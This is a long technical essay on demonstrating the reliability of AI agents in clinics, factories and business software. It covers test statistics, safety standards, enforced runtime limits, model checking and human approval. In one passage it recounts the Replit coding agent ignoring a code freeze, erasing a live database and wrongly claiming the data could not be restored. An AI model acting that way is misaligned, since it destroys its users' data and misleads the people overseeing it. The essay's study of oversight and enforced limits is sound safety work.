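Σ (from i = 0 to k) [n! / (i!(n − i)!)] pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

| Failures seen | Upper limit after 250 runs | Upper limit after 1,250 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 0.24% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 0.38% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0.50% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 0.62% |

After one failure, the clinic would need about 400 runs in total, with no further failure, to get back to 1.2%.

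After a fault is repaired, testers can't keep counting passed tests as if it had never happened. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only a long failure-free period afterwards can show that it didn't. Later repairs also bring less benefit, because the most frequent faults show up first. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini examined from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

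### What safety standards require

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a plant when the pressure gets too high. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Safety integrity covers dangerous failures from random hardware faults and from systematic causes such as software (IEC, 2022).

The levels use two scales, which Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, lists in its product documents. For a function that a plant needs at most once a year, engineers use the probability of a dangerous failure each time it is needed. For a function needed more often, they use the number of dangerous failures per hour. The table also shows how long a record without failures would put the 95% limit at the upper end of each band.

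| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |

Showing that a system has no more than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour takes about 30 million failure-free hours of testing. That is around 3,400 years on one machine, or 3.4 years on a thousand identical machines if nobody changes them during the test.

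By the numbers alone, 250 clean renewals would put the hospital agent in the SIL 1 band, and 1,250 would put it in SIL 2. This comparison makes the agent look safer than it is, because a plant may need its shutdown system once a year, while a clinic may renew a hundred prescriptions a day. At that volume, an agent with a failure rate of 0.24% would make a wrong decision about every four days.

IEC 61508 prescribes stricter software development practices at higher safety integrity levels, rather than setting a separate failure rate for software or requiring anyone to run it for 3,400 years. It also bars engineers from claiming fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour for a control system they didn't build to the standard. A factory agent that retunes a controller would very probably fall under this limit, so a plant that needs a lower rate has to get it from separate protection.

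### How aviation and driving met the limit

Some equipment in civil aircraft must have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures an hour. Littlewood and Strigini note that this still leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait an average of ten billion hours, or over 1.1 million years, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years. Having several separately written programs vote on each output didn't solve the problem, because such programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

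Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for slow systems that testers can run fast. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days. But they warned that slow systems usually need more time per input, and that someone must also decide whether each output was right. Although the factory agent might retune a line only once a day, it faces both problems. A single agent run can take minutes, and the graders described earlier make mistakes far more often than once in a million runs.

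Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking how long a system will keep working. For an observer with no other knowledge, the probability that a system survives another t hours after t₀ clean hours is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000, and about a 0.1% chance of a million.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety, using the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that the cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. To show that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the same fleet would have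 to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years.

Common failures require much less testing. For reported crashes of any kind, the developer would need only 1.6 million miles without a crash, about a month's driving. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes the same difference between common and rare failures in tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour from AI models. If a harm occurs in 1% of attempts, 299 attempts without harm keep the chance of wrongly passing the model below 5%, so AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 attempts, testers would need about 300,000 attempts.

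These industries still gather evidence of safety. Aviation authorities examine how developers specify, write, review and test software, under a standard then called DO-178B. Engineers keep designs simple, change trusted designs in small steps, and prove particular properties mathematically. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

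It is less clear how much safety these methods deliver. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence of how much good development practice reduces failures. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but confidence in the results then depended on the accuracy of the simulator and the test oracle. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Of the older methods, changing a trusted design in small steps may be the hardest to use with agents, because a supplier that replaces the language model changes the part that makes the decisions.

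### Why agent runs can count for less

An agent that takes many steps has many chances to fail. If a run needs all 100 of its steps to succeed, and each step succeeds 99% of the time independently of the others, the run succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For the whole run to succeed 99% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 10,000 attempts. Real agents sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, so this calculation can underestimate their success rate. Tests of whole runs already include this compounding, but it becomes a problem when a supplier tests single steps or short tasks and then makes claims about long ones.

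Compounding helps the tester when the agent should not complete the long task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of dangerous multi-step tasks, such as an agent setting up its own computing infrastructure. Testers start the agent just before each milestone and see whether it gets past. Suppose there are four milestones and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If any failure sends it back to the beginning, testers can be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the same 1% limit holds for only 10 attempts.

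An enterprise agent that saves notes and half-finished work is closer to the case with 10 attempts. Both figures also depend on the agent never doing better in service, whatever has happened before, than it did from the testers' prepared starting points. The test doesn't check this.

Similar runs cause a different problem. Suppose the 250 renewals consist of 25 patient histories, each in ten versions with different names and wording. If the agent misreads one version of a history, it will probably misread several others. Statisticians describe this with a within-group correlation ρ, which is 0 if the runs in a group are unrelated and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. With groups of m runs, the effective number of independent runs is

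n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 250 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 68

for a correlation of 0.3. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1.2% to about 4.3%. At a correlation of 1, the 250 runs would count as 25 and the limit would be 11.3%.

The 0.3 is only an illustration, and the formula is an approximation when no runs fail. Worse, testers can't estimate the correlation from runs that all passed, because those results don't vary. They have to use similar tests in which some runs failed.

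Results from repeated runs suggest that the correlation between an agent's attempts at the same task can be substantial. Researchers use pass^k for the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of k attempts. In the CRM tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed an average of 85.53% of the tasks per round and 78.20% in all three rounds. If each attempt had independently had an 85.53% chance of success, it would have completed only about 63% in all three. The failures were concentrated in certain tasks, so testers learn less from repeating a task than from adding a new one.

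A model update may make the earlier count invalid. The driving calculation assumes that the system and its use stay the same, as Strigini noted in a mailing-list message quoted by Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Suppose a clinic handles 100 renewals a day and its supplier replaces the model every two months. Each model then completes about 6,000 renewals. Even if doctors check every one and find no failures, that model's record alone cannot show a failure rate below 0.05%. Stored memory can also make the count invalid, even without an update.

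Finally, approvals measure how the agent performs under review, but an operator who wants to stop reviewing needs to know how it performs without review. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* draws this distinction. In the clinic, doctors correct bad entries before the agent reads them again, so later runs start from cleaner records than they would without review. The count also leaves out any failure that the doctors overlook.

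### Getting more out of the same tests

The clinic could make a narrower claim by limiting the agent to renewals of one blood-pressure drug for adults whose tests are all on file. It could then draw its test cases at random from such requests. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a formula for the number of random cases needed within a declared range of conditions. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 770 cases if the true rate is 0.5%, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 7,700 if the true rate is 0.05%.

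This approach assumes that the test cases occur in the same proportions as real requests, and that software or staff keep other requests away from the agent. If the clinic pools 1,250 clean renewals from five drug classes, with 250 each, the 0.24% limit therefore applies only to that mixture. The limit for any one class is still 1.2%. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports no failures in 604 attempts to turn written descriptions into formal engineering models, and likewise applies the resulting limit of about 0.5% only to the mixture of language models and tasks tested.

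Severity weighting sensibly counts a poisoning as worse than a needless referral, but it can't replace missing data. Suppose a clinic gives a needless referral a weight of 1 and a poisoning a weight of 1,000. In 250 renewals it sees five needless referrals and no poisonings. The referrals add 0.02 to the average harm per renewal, but poisonings could add as much as 12, because the clinic can't rule out a poisoning rate of 1.2%. Almost all the possible harm comes from an event that nobody has observed. The method also assumes that people can agree on the weights and recognise a severe failure when it occurs.

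Bayesian methods use what the assessor knew before the test. Suppose an earlier version of the agent completed 1,000 clean renewals and the new version has completed 250. If the clinic counts the old runs in full, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.24%. If it counts each old run as half a run, the limit is about 0.4%, and if it ignores them, the limit is 1.2%. The calculation is easy, but somebody has to justify the weight given to the old runs, and the 250 new runs can't determine what it should be.

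Littlewood and Strigini show how much a reliability claim can depend on the assessor's prior belief. An assessor who claims a median time to failure of a million hours after only 1,000 hours of testing must have believed nearly as much before testing. A supplier's good record doesn't justify that belief either. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees n out of n projects succeed should give the next one a success probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten projects.

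Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to keep assessors from claiming more than they can justify. They state only the few beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable assumptions consistent with those beliefs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies this approach to tests that may not be independent. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) extends it to vehicle records that omit details of past operation, and these gaps should weaken any claim about future reliability. A hospital faces much the same problem if it knows only how many renewals its supplier's other customers have processed.

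Testers probably learn the most for their effort from tests aimed at rare hazardous conditions. Suppose 2% of renewal requests come from patients whose kidney test is overdue. A random sample of 250 requests would include about five of them. Testers can instead create 250 requests that all involve an overdue test. If the agent stops every time, its failure rate in this condition is at most 1.2%, and the condition can add at most 1.2% × 2%, or 0.024%, to the overall failure rate. The clinic would need about 12,500 random requests to learn as much.

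For this to work, the clinic has to know how often the condition occurs, and the constructed cases have to be as hard as the real ones. Above all, somebody has to think of the condition. A test programme built around overdue tests would have missed the scanned letter in the lithium case, because the record showed a result that looked acceptable.

Testers can also save runs by basing the decision to stop on the results so far. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other systems that act in the physical world, describes a sequential test that compares two robot control policies over 10 to 50 trials and needs up to 32% fewer trials at the same error rates. The stopping rule has to be part of the test's design, because a tester who stops when the results look good will pass too many bad agents.

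If the runs don't show whether an agent meets its requirement, the test report should say so. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for retesting agents after changes, allows a verdict of insufficient evidence as well as pass and fail. Suppose an agent has to succeed at least 85% of the time and passes 45 of 50 runs. Its observed rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the test hasn't shown that the agent meets the requirement. The agent would have needed to pass at least 48 of the 50 runs to show that.

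## Limits enforced outside the model

Testing can show that an agent rarely fails, but showing the very low failure rates that dangerous machinery requires would take too many tests to be practical. Engineers therefore also limit what an agent can do when it fails. They use runtime constraints, which are rules that software outside the model checks before or during each action, and they require each change to pass checks before it reaches the machine. An instruction to the agent, such as "never raise the tension above 50 newtons", is not an enforced limit, because it works only if the model follows it.

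### From a hazard to a rule that software can check

Before setting limits, engineers have to work out what could go wrong. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways each part of a system can fail and what would follow, and usually rate each failure by how severe, likely and hard to detect it is. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry, starts from what the plant is meant to do. A team goes through the plant section by section, combining guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and temperature to describe possible deviations, and asks what could cause each one and what it would do. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from the losses people want to prevent and looks for commands that could lead to them.

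FMEA suits an agent's tools and sensors, but it would probably have missed the lithium case, in which no part broke. STPA fits agents better because it also covers commands that are unsafe even when every part works as designed.

The factory agent might retune a line that unwinds plastic film, coats it and winds it up again. The losses to prevent are an injured worker and a ruined batch. The hazard is that the tension exceeds the film's strength while somebody is standing at the rollers. In STPA, a command can be unsafe in four ways, and each applies here:

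- The agent fails to give a command that the line needs, such as lowering the gain after an operator loads thinner film.
- It gives a harmful command, such as raising the gain when the tension is already oscillating.
- It gives a command at the wrong time, such as changing the gain while the line is still speeding up.
- It keeps a command in force too long, such as leaving a start-up setting in place for the rest of the shift.

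The engineers can now write a constraint. The controller accepts a new gain only if the guard is closed, the tension has stayed within 5 newtons of its target for the past minute, and the new gain is both within 10% of the old one and in the approved range for the loaded film. Software can check these conditions with a switch, a sensor, a subtraction and a table. The film check is the weakest because it relies on what the operator last entered. The constraint also doesn't address the first unsafe command, since it can't make the agent lower a gain.

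An enterprise agent that can send any database command is much harder to analyse, because the possible commands are unlimited. A company can restrict the agent to ten defined operations, such as "change one customer's address".

Language models can help to write constraints. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, used one at the design stage to turn a machine-safety standard into a rule for a robot that works near people. Ordinary software then enforces the rule, with no language model involved:

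d(t) ≥ v_max · T_stop + d_offset

Here d is the distance between the person and the robot, v_max is the highest speed at which they can approach each other, and T_stop is the time the system needs to detect the person and decide. The offset d_offset allows for braking, and Huang and colleagues suggest setting it to 1.5 times the robot's braking distance.

This rule can leave too little room. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards an arm that moves at 1 metre a second and brakes evenly to a stop in 0.4 seconds, over 0.2 metres. With a detection time of 0.058 seconds, the rule requires 0.15 + 0.3 = 0.45 metres. But the person walks another 0.64 metres while the arm brakes, so the safe distance is about 1 metre. At half a metre, the person would be far enough away under the rule, but the moving arm could still hit them. Huang and colleagues require engineers to verify what the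 model drafts, and the engineers would have to catch mistakes like this one.

Engineers can enforce a constraint in four main ways.

| Check | Inputs | Decision | Output | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Controller program, required property, model of the machine | Can the program reach a state that breaks the property? | A proof, or a sequence of events that breaks it | The property or the machine model may be wrong |
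| Simulation | Proposed change, model of the line, limits | Does the simulated line stay within the limits? | Approval or rejection | The real line may behave differently |
| Runtime assurance | Live readings, next command, set of safe states | Can a backup still keep the line safe after this command? | The command, a corrected command, or the backup's command | A sensor may be wrong, or the takeover too late |
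| Permissions and rules | Tool call, agent's identity, current records | Do the rules allow this call? | Permission, refusal, or a question to a person | A harmful call may look like a permitted one |

### Checking controller code before it runs

Some agents write the program for a machine's controller. A model checker is software that explores every state such a program can reach, given a model of the machine, and looks for one that breaks a stated property. For a press, the property might be

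G ¬(guard_open ∧ press_closing)

where G means "in every reachable state", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The press never closes while the guard is open.

A generated program might check the guard only when the worker pushes the start button, then keep the press moving until it reaches the bottom. A tester who always closes the guard first would see no fault. A model checker would find the case where the guard opens while the press is halfway down, and return that sequence as a counterexample that an engineer or the agent can use to repair the program.

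The proof applies only to the variables in the program. If a worker has taped down the guard switch, the controller will read the guard as closed even when it is open, and the proof will still hold. The press also needs time to stop, so it can crush a hand even if the program withdraws the closing command immediately. An agent that writes both the program and the property can make the same mistake in both, as happened with the receiver sensor in the PLCWorld tests.

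*From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) summarises two earlier attempts to formally verify generated controller code. In LLM4PLC, feedback from a compiler, a grammar checker and a verifier, and guidance from a user, raised the success rate on a manufacturing testbed from 47% to 72%. Agents4PLC, which automates the process, produced verifiable programs for 68% of easy tasks and 42.3% of medium ones, using GPT-4o on only 23 tasks. Newer models would probably do better. These figures measure how often the systems produced acceptable code, not how often a verified program later caused a hazard on a real machine.

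Kersting and Benndorf's agent runs on real equipment, a small machine that sorts metal discs by colour. Its four levels of access are giving advice, writing code, compiling the code, and loading it into the controller once an engineer confirms. They showed that this works on one machine but have not yet measured how often it goes wrong. Successful compilation shows that the controller can run the program, but not where the discs will go. They had to describe the machine's layout to the model because the list of signals didn't show where the disc magazines stood or which way the belt ran. A model checker would need the same information.

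### Trying a change in simulation

The retuning agent changes settings but not the program, so its engineers need to know how the line will respond to a new gain. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for a film line much like the one above. Software tries the agent's proposed settings on a simulated line and approves them only if they pass three tests.

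The first test limits the torque u that each motor applies and how quickly the torque changes:

u_min ≤ u(t) ≤ u_max and |du/dt| ≤ r_max

The second requires the new settings to perform better than the current ones on a combined score of tracking error, overshoot and settling time. The third varies the simulated line's physical properties θ, such as friction and roller size, by up to a chosen amount ε. In the worst case, the outputs y must stay close to their targets:

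max over ‖Δθ‖ ≤ ε of ‖y(t; θ + Δθ) − y_ref(t)‖ < δ

The third test is the most important because the simulation is never exactly right. The test protects the line only if the simulation's actual error is smaller than ε, and someone has to choose ε before knowing how large that error is.

The second test measures quality, and it could interfere with safety. An engineer who wants to run a line with a worn bearing more gently may accept slower, less accurate control, but the filter would reject those settings if they scored worse in simulation. The score also adds together newtons, seconds and percentages. For the chosen controller, overshoot is 16.31%, tracking error is 0.38 newtons and settling time is 1.62 seconds. If overshoot enters the score as a percentage, it outweighs everything else, and a change that doubled the tracking error would pass if it cut overshoot by one percentage point.

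Li and colleagues report that two rounds of changes reduced the tension error from 2.36 to 1.04 newtons, compared with 1.62 for a standard controller that plans several steps ahead. In a second task, in which the line speeds up tenfold, three rounds reduced the error from 1.67 to 0.29 newtons, compared with 1.01 for the standard controller. All of these results come from simulation. The "real" line in the experiment is a second simulated model with different properties, although the abstract mentions a lab-scale system, and Li and colleagues leave physical tests for later. They ran the film at 0.01 to 0.1 metres a second and note that control becomes harder at production speeds.

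The experiment still shows how misleading a simulation can be. The first controller had an error of 0.38 newtons in the simulation used to design it. On the stand-in for the real line, its error was 2.36 newtons, about six times as much, and its commands oscillated, even though the design process had included checks of stability and constraints. A plant that relied on simulation alone would have discovered the mismatch only when it ran film on the real line.

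### A trusted controller that can take over

Runtime assurance works while the line is moving. The agent, or the controller it has tuned, runs the line as long as the state stays well inside a safe set. A monitor tracks the state and switches control to a simple backup controller before the line can leave that set. Engineers can verify the backup thoroughly because it does only one thing, such as slowing the rollers to a stop.

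The monitor has to switch to the backup before the film reaches its breaking tension, because the backup takes time to stop the rise. Suppose the film breaks at 60 newtons and the backup needs half a second. If the tension is rising by 20 newtons a second, the backup has to take over by 50 newtons. At 4 newtons a second, it can take over as late as 58. Any delay in the sensor uses up part of this margin.

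A control barrier function achieves something similar with smaller corrections. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the film, h = 60 − T, where T is the tension. The software then requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh

so the tension may rise by at most α(60 − T) newtons a second. With α = 2 per second, the limit is 40 newtons a second when the tension is 40, 10 when it is 55, and zero when it reaches 60. If the agent's command would exceed the limit, the software replaces it with the nearest command that doesn't.

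This guarantee depends on a good model of how the film responds to the motors, and on motors strong enough to make the correction. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on physical robots in which barrier functions substantially reduced safety violations by language models' plans. It also warns that the guarantees weaken when assumptions about the surroundings stop being true.

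Huang and colleagues tested their distance rule on real hardware. Two small computers, each with its own detection software, monitor the area around a robot and can stop it. Over 10,000 detection cycles in three scenes, the system took 35 to 40 milliseconds on average to detect and decide, and never more than about 58. When the team deliberately caused faults, the system detected a hung processor in 2 milliseconds and a power drop in 38 milliseconds, but took 2 seconds to detect a sensor fault because the developers had set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. A person can walk about 3 metres in that time, so safety depends on the other computer until the fault is detected.

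These tests measured speed but not how often the detector misses a person, which matters at least as much because a fast decision doesn't help someone the software hasn't detected. Huang and colleagues present the system as a path towards a recognised level of machine safety but don't claim certification.

### Permissions and rules for business software

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-company community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his account on X, he had told the agent repeatedly not to change anything without his permission. But the agent ran a command that erased the live database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then wrote that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

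The freeze Lemkin ordered existed only as text in a conversation. The agent still had credentials to erase the live database, and no software checked its command against the freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said such a deletion should never be possible. He announced automatic separation of development and live databases, and a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything. With separate databases, the same mistaken command would have erased a test copy.

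The simplest protection is to leave dangerous permissions out of the agent's credentials. For example, a database can allow the agent's account to read every table and add rows to two of them, but not to delete anything. It then rejects every delete command from that account, so the protection doesn't depend on anyone predicting the agent's reasoning.

Many jobs require the agent to change data, so companies also limit the size of each change. The database can carry out an update provisionally, count the affected rows, and undo the change if there are more than 100. This would catch an update command that rewrites an entire table because it has no condition. But an agent could still make a thousand updates of 99 rows each, so the company also needs a daily limit on the total number of rows changed. A row limit wouldn't stop a command that removes a whole table, because that command doesn't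 update any rows, so the agent's credentials must not allow such commands.

Rule languages can express conditions that ordinary permissions can't. Each rule in AgentSpec, a small language of this kind, has a trigger, a condition and a response. A rule for the Replit case could run before each database command, check whether the command would change live data during a freeze, and stop the agent if so. Other responses include asking a person. The freeze must be a setting that the rule can read but the agent can't change.

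According to Bensalem and colleagues, AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions in tests of agents that control robots or similar devices. Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of actions, such as checking a customer's identity before issuing a refund, allowed no violations of its rules on retail and airline benchmarks. ShieldAgent, which extracts rules from policy documents, recovered 90.1% of the relevant rules. None of these results comes from a company's live database.

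A 90% block rate is useful against mistakes that nobody can describe exactly. For a command that the agent never needs, withholding permission is better because it doesn't rely on a rule to recognise the danger. Neither helps much when the harmful call looks ordinary. For example, the database can't distinguish a $400 payment to the wrong supplier from one to the right supplier.

### Why plants keep safety apart from control

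Process plants have long had a separate system used only for safety. On a pressure vessel, the ordinary controller might hold the pressure at 8 bar. The safety system has its own sensor, logic and valve, and it releases the pressure at 10 bar whatever the controller is doing, so the protection doesn't depend on the controller if the controller causes the problem. Engineers can also keep the safety system small and leave it unchanged for years while retuning the controller whenever the product changes.

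This arrangement suits the factory agent because nobody has to prove that the agent is extremely reliable. If the agent's bad settings push the pressure towards the limit once a year, and the safety system fails at most 1% of the times it is needed, the vessel will exceed its limit at most about once in a hundred years. But if the agent experiments freely and pushes the pressure up once a week, the vessel could exceed its limit about every two years with the same safety system. The plant therefore has to count how often the agent triggers the safety system. It also has to keep the agent from changing the 10-bar setting.

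In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries recommended a similar separation in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. This voluntary guidance for critical infrastructure, led by the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, covers operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because they may be unreliable and can invent information.

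CISA and its partners advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, warning that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and operators should decide in advance which results will trigger that return. Operators should also add the ways the AI can fail to their existing safety procedures, and test the AI on separate equipment, eventually with real controllers connected, before using it in the plant.

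The advice on data is harder to reconcile with the factory agent. The agencies prefer that plants send data out to the AI system and give it no permanent access to the control network. Under this arrangement, an agent can read tension data and recommend a gain, but it can change the gain only if another system checks and applies each proposal. This slows the agent, though probably not by much if it retunes a line once a day. The guidance describes language models as typically used at the business levels of a plant's network, well above the controllers, so an agent that writes to a controller goes beyond this typical use.

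The guidance contains no test results, and the agencies acknowledge that existing technical standards for AI mostly concern office systems. International standards bodies are working on this gap. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and in the design of safety functions. The pressure vessel is an example of the second use, and the model-drafted distance rule is an example of the third. The document is a technical report, so it describes methods but doesn't set requirements.

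A stricter successor, TS 22440, has been slow to appear. ISO/IEC registered the project for its first part, on requirements, in May 2024. ISO/IEC describes the proposed second part as guidance, including on conventional safety functions around a system that uses AI. The third part contains examples, and the comment period on a committee draft closed in April 2026. A committee draft can still change a good deal, so a plant that already needs a safety case has to rely on the established standards for the protective system and make a separate safety argument for the agent.

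### When two safeguards fail together

Engineers often add a second safeguard in case the first one fails. If each fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

Now let a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats both, such as a power cut. The shared cause occurs 0.1% of the time, and each safeguard fails for its own reasons 0.9% of the time. The probability that both fail is then about

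0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.00108, or 0.11%

This is about eleven times the first figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would reduce the total only to about 0.10%, while halving the probability of the shared cause would reduce it to about 0.06%. Engineers call the failure of several safeguards from one shared cause a common-cause failure, and they look for it before multiplying probabilities.

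An agent and its checker can fail for the same reason, and the shared cause is easy to overlook. A model that reviews another model's plan may misread the same sentence, particularly if both come from the same supplier. A rule that checks the date of a kidney test may use the same incomplete query as the hospital agent. The two computers in the robot system are identical, so even with separate power supplies they protect well against a burnt-out board but much less against the detection software failing to recognise a person in unusual clothing.

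The 10% in this calculation is only an example. To estimate the real share, a team has to record cases in which one safeguard failed and check whether the other failed too. If each safeguard fails 1% of the time, this takes thousands of trials. Choosing safeguards that work differently is usually more practical. A spring-loaded pressure valve, for example, can't share a language model's misunderstanding because it doesn't process language.

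### Whether one layer can be enough

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer of enforcement is enough for agents, because three parts of safety have to be checked at different times. Software can check before the agent acts whether its plan matches the user's intent and the applicable policies. It can check whether the agent is certified to act in its surroundings only when sensor data arrives, and whether the resulting movement stays within physical limits only while the movement is happening.

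No filter on the agent's written plan can detect that someone has just walked into the robot's path. In the lithium case, checking the plan "look up the latest test, then renew" would not have caught the problem, which was in the data the lookup returned.

The claim that safety requires three layers is weaker. Bensalem and colleagues say in an appendix that they don't consider a single layer logically impossible. Their argument rests on three requirements, one for each part of safety, and they count a single component that makes all three checks in turn as three layers with hidden boundaries. Any single layer that worked would therefore count as three, which makes the claim very hard to refute. There is still a practical argument for visible boundaries, because they let outside assessors test each check separately.

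The requirement that all policy checks take place before the agent observes the world is also too strict for some work. The clinic's policy allows a renewal only after a recent test, and nobody can apply that policy without looking up the test. The enterprise agent doesn't move anything, so it has little need for a separate layer for physical movement. One layer can also be enough for a single hazard. For example, a hard-wired switch that cuts power to the press when the guard opens protects the worker's hand whatever the agent does.

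None of the 16 agents scored above 60% on AgentSafetyBench, a set of safety tests, and they did worse on behaviour than on the content of their answers. The paper's benchmark results show that the agents needed better protection, but not whether three layers work better than one. Testing that would require comparing the two setups on the same tasks, and Bensalem and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

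Their numerical example has problems too. They assume that the three layers succeed 95%, 90% and 92% of the time. The probability that all three succeed is then at least

0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77

This lower limit is correct and doesn't assume that the layers fail independently. The paper then adds the probabilities that pairs of layers fail together and presents the result, 0.83, as a better lower limit. That figure is actually an upper limit, as the paper's next line shows by calculating the exact value, 0.826. A second calculation that should also be exact gives 0.857, so the assumed inputs can't all be true at once. The paper describes the figures as illustrative, and even the highest would mean a failure in one run out of seven.

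Bensalem and colleagues describe the assumption that layers fail independently as pessimistic, which is true only of layers that guard against different hazards. All of those layers have to work, so the result is slightly better if their failures coincide. If two such layers each fail 1% of the time, at least one fails in 1.99% of cases when the failures are independent, and in 1.89% when a tenth of them share a cause. For two safeguards against the same hazard, assuming independence is dangerously optimistic, as the previous calculation showed. An assessor therefore has to know which arrangement a supplier is describing before accepting any combined figure.

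### Harm that depends on meaning

The hospital agent also writes notes. In the lithium case, the harm came from its statement that the patient's monitoring was in order. Software can check that a note has a date, names the right patient and mentions a kidney test, but it can't tell from the wording whether such a statement is true.

Rules that match words raise false alarms and miss real cases. A rule that alerts a doctor whenever a note contains "tremor", a possible sign of lithium poisoning, would be triggered by "no tremor" and miss "her hands shake when she pours tea". A rule that looks for "allergic to penicillin" might record the mother's allergy as the patient's. Each fix adds another exception, and soon nobody can say what the rules allow when combined.

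Bensalem and colleagues list translating informal intentions and policies into checkable rules as an open problem. They want guarantees to weaken gradually when an agent's behaviour departs a little from what its designers assumed, but this requires a way to measure how far apart two behaviours are. Engineers can measure this difference for tensions and speeds. No accepted measure exists for clinical language, where changing one word may make no difference or reverse the meaning.

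A clinic can still have the agent record some information in a form that software can check. The agent could fill in separate fields for the test, its date, its result and the laboratory, instead of writing "monitoring in order". Software can then block the renewal if the date is eleven months old. The clinic can also label the agent's free text as unverified and keep later runs from using it as evidence.

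The fields would still not capture the scanned letter or a patient's passing remark that she has started taking ibuprofen, which can raise lithium levels. Another model could check the full note for such remarks, but it would have the same error rates as other model judges. Otherwise, a pharmacist or doctor has to read the note.

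## Human approval and supervision

A person has to check when software can't tell whether a note is true or a payment goes to the right supplier. How much this check helps depends on what the person can see, how long they have to decide, and how many similar cases they have already approved that day.

### Where a person can act

A person can act at six points in a run, and each one exposes different errors.

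| Point | What the person can see | Errors they can catch | Errors likely to get past them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The task, the agent's permissions and its limits | A vague instruction, or a permission the task doesn't need | Anything that depends on data the agent hasn't retrieved yet |
| Approving a plan | The steps the agent intends to take | A missing step or a needless risk | Bad data during the run, or steps that depart from the plan |
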